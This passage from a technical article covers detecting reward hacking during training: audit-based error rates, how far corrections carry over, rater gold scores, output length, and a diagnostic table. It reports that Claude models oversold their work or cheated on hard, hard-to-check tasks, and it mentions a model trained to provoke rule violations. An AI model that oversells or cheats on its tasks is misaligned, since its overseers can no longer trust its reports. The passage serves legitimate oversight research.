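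Redwood Research's account fits incomplete carry-over. Its author, who worked mostly with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, found that the models oversold their work or cheated mainly on large, difficult tasks and on tasks that a program can't easily check. The author blames the way developers grade such tasks in training, but the account has no comparison that could separate the effect of grading from the effect of difficulty.

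No experiment can measure how much improvement carries over to a task that experts can't check, because that would require expert verdicts on the task. A developer can estimate it by choosing a kind of prompt that experts can audit and keeping those verdicts out of training. Suppose errors fall from 10% to 1% on the kinds of prompt where training penalizes them, and from 10% to 6% on the withheld kind. Then about 44% of the improvement has carried over. The uncheckable prompts may differ more from the audited ones than the withheld kind does, so the developer should withhold the kind most similar to the uncheckable prompts and treat the result as an optimistic estimate.

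### What to plot during training

Some readings on the charts will look alarming by chance. Four measurements at ten points in training give 40 readings, and with 95% intervals about two of them will look alarming even if nothing has changed. A fresh sample can settle most such cases. Waiting for several more checkpoints is riskier, because in Moya and colleagues' analysis one part of the push toward accepted errors grows as those errors make up a larger share of approved outputs.

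A steady error rate also doesn't show whether audits are working if the policy is barely being updated. In one training run in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, the policy skipped 124 of 150 updates because it had already solved the task, and its test results hardly changed. A low error rate doesn't prove that a problem is over either, since errors returned in one of Li and colleagues' low-budget runs.

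It also helps to count how many kinds of error an audit finds, as well as the total number of errors. *PROBE* (2026) trains a model to provoke AI agents into breaking rules. One version of its reward led to 1,914 detected violations per 100 conversations and another led to 1,090, but both found violations of only 55% of the rules.

Output length is worth plotting because it takes no extra work and can change when error rates don't. Li and colleagues report that their main measures, errors and correctness on training outputs, did not detect a drift in length. In Countdown-Code, outputs late in training averaged 677 to 1,117 tokens under the group-level correction, depending on the seed, compared with 749 to 847 under Li and colleagues' own rule. Accuracy fell by a similar amount in every seed, so length was a sign that something had changed but could not by itself explain the drop.

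In the table, the gold score is the raters' accuracy on gold items, and the audit score is the share of their live ratings that experts confirm.

| What to plot | Movement | What it suggests | What to do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted-error rate from random audits, with a 95% interval | Rises by more than chance would explain | A new exploit, or penalties that are too weak | Return to the starting audit rate, sort the errors by kind, and repair the cheap feedback |
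| | Falls | Real improvement, or errors that experts miss | Apply a different check to approved outputs before reducing audits |
| | Stays flat | Too few catches, or a policy that is hardly changing | Count catches per update and groups with mixed rewards |
| Gold score against audit score | Gold score holds, audit score falls | Outdated gold items, raters who recognize them, or outputs that are harder to judge | Add gold items from recent audits and compare scores on old and new ones |
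| | Both fall | Tired, careless or less skilled raters | Check workloads and recent recruits, then retrain |
| Reserved-audit gap (error rate on reserved prompts minus the rate on training prompts) | Widens | The correction works mainly on audited prompts | Audit more varied prompts or train a detector |
| | Stays near zero while both rates fall | The correction has spread, or both sets share a blind spot | Apply a different check to both sets |
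| Output length | Rises | Padding that impresses graders, or noisy updates | Compare error rates at similar lengths and count outputs cut off at the limit |
| | Drops suddenly | Skipped work, or a new shortcut | Read a random sample and audit the shortest approved outputs |
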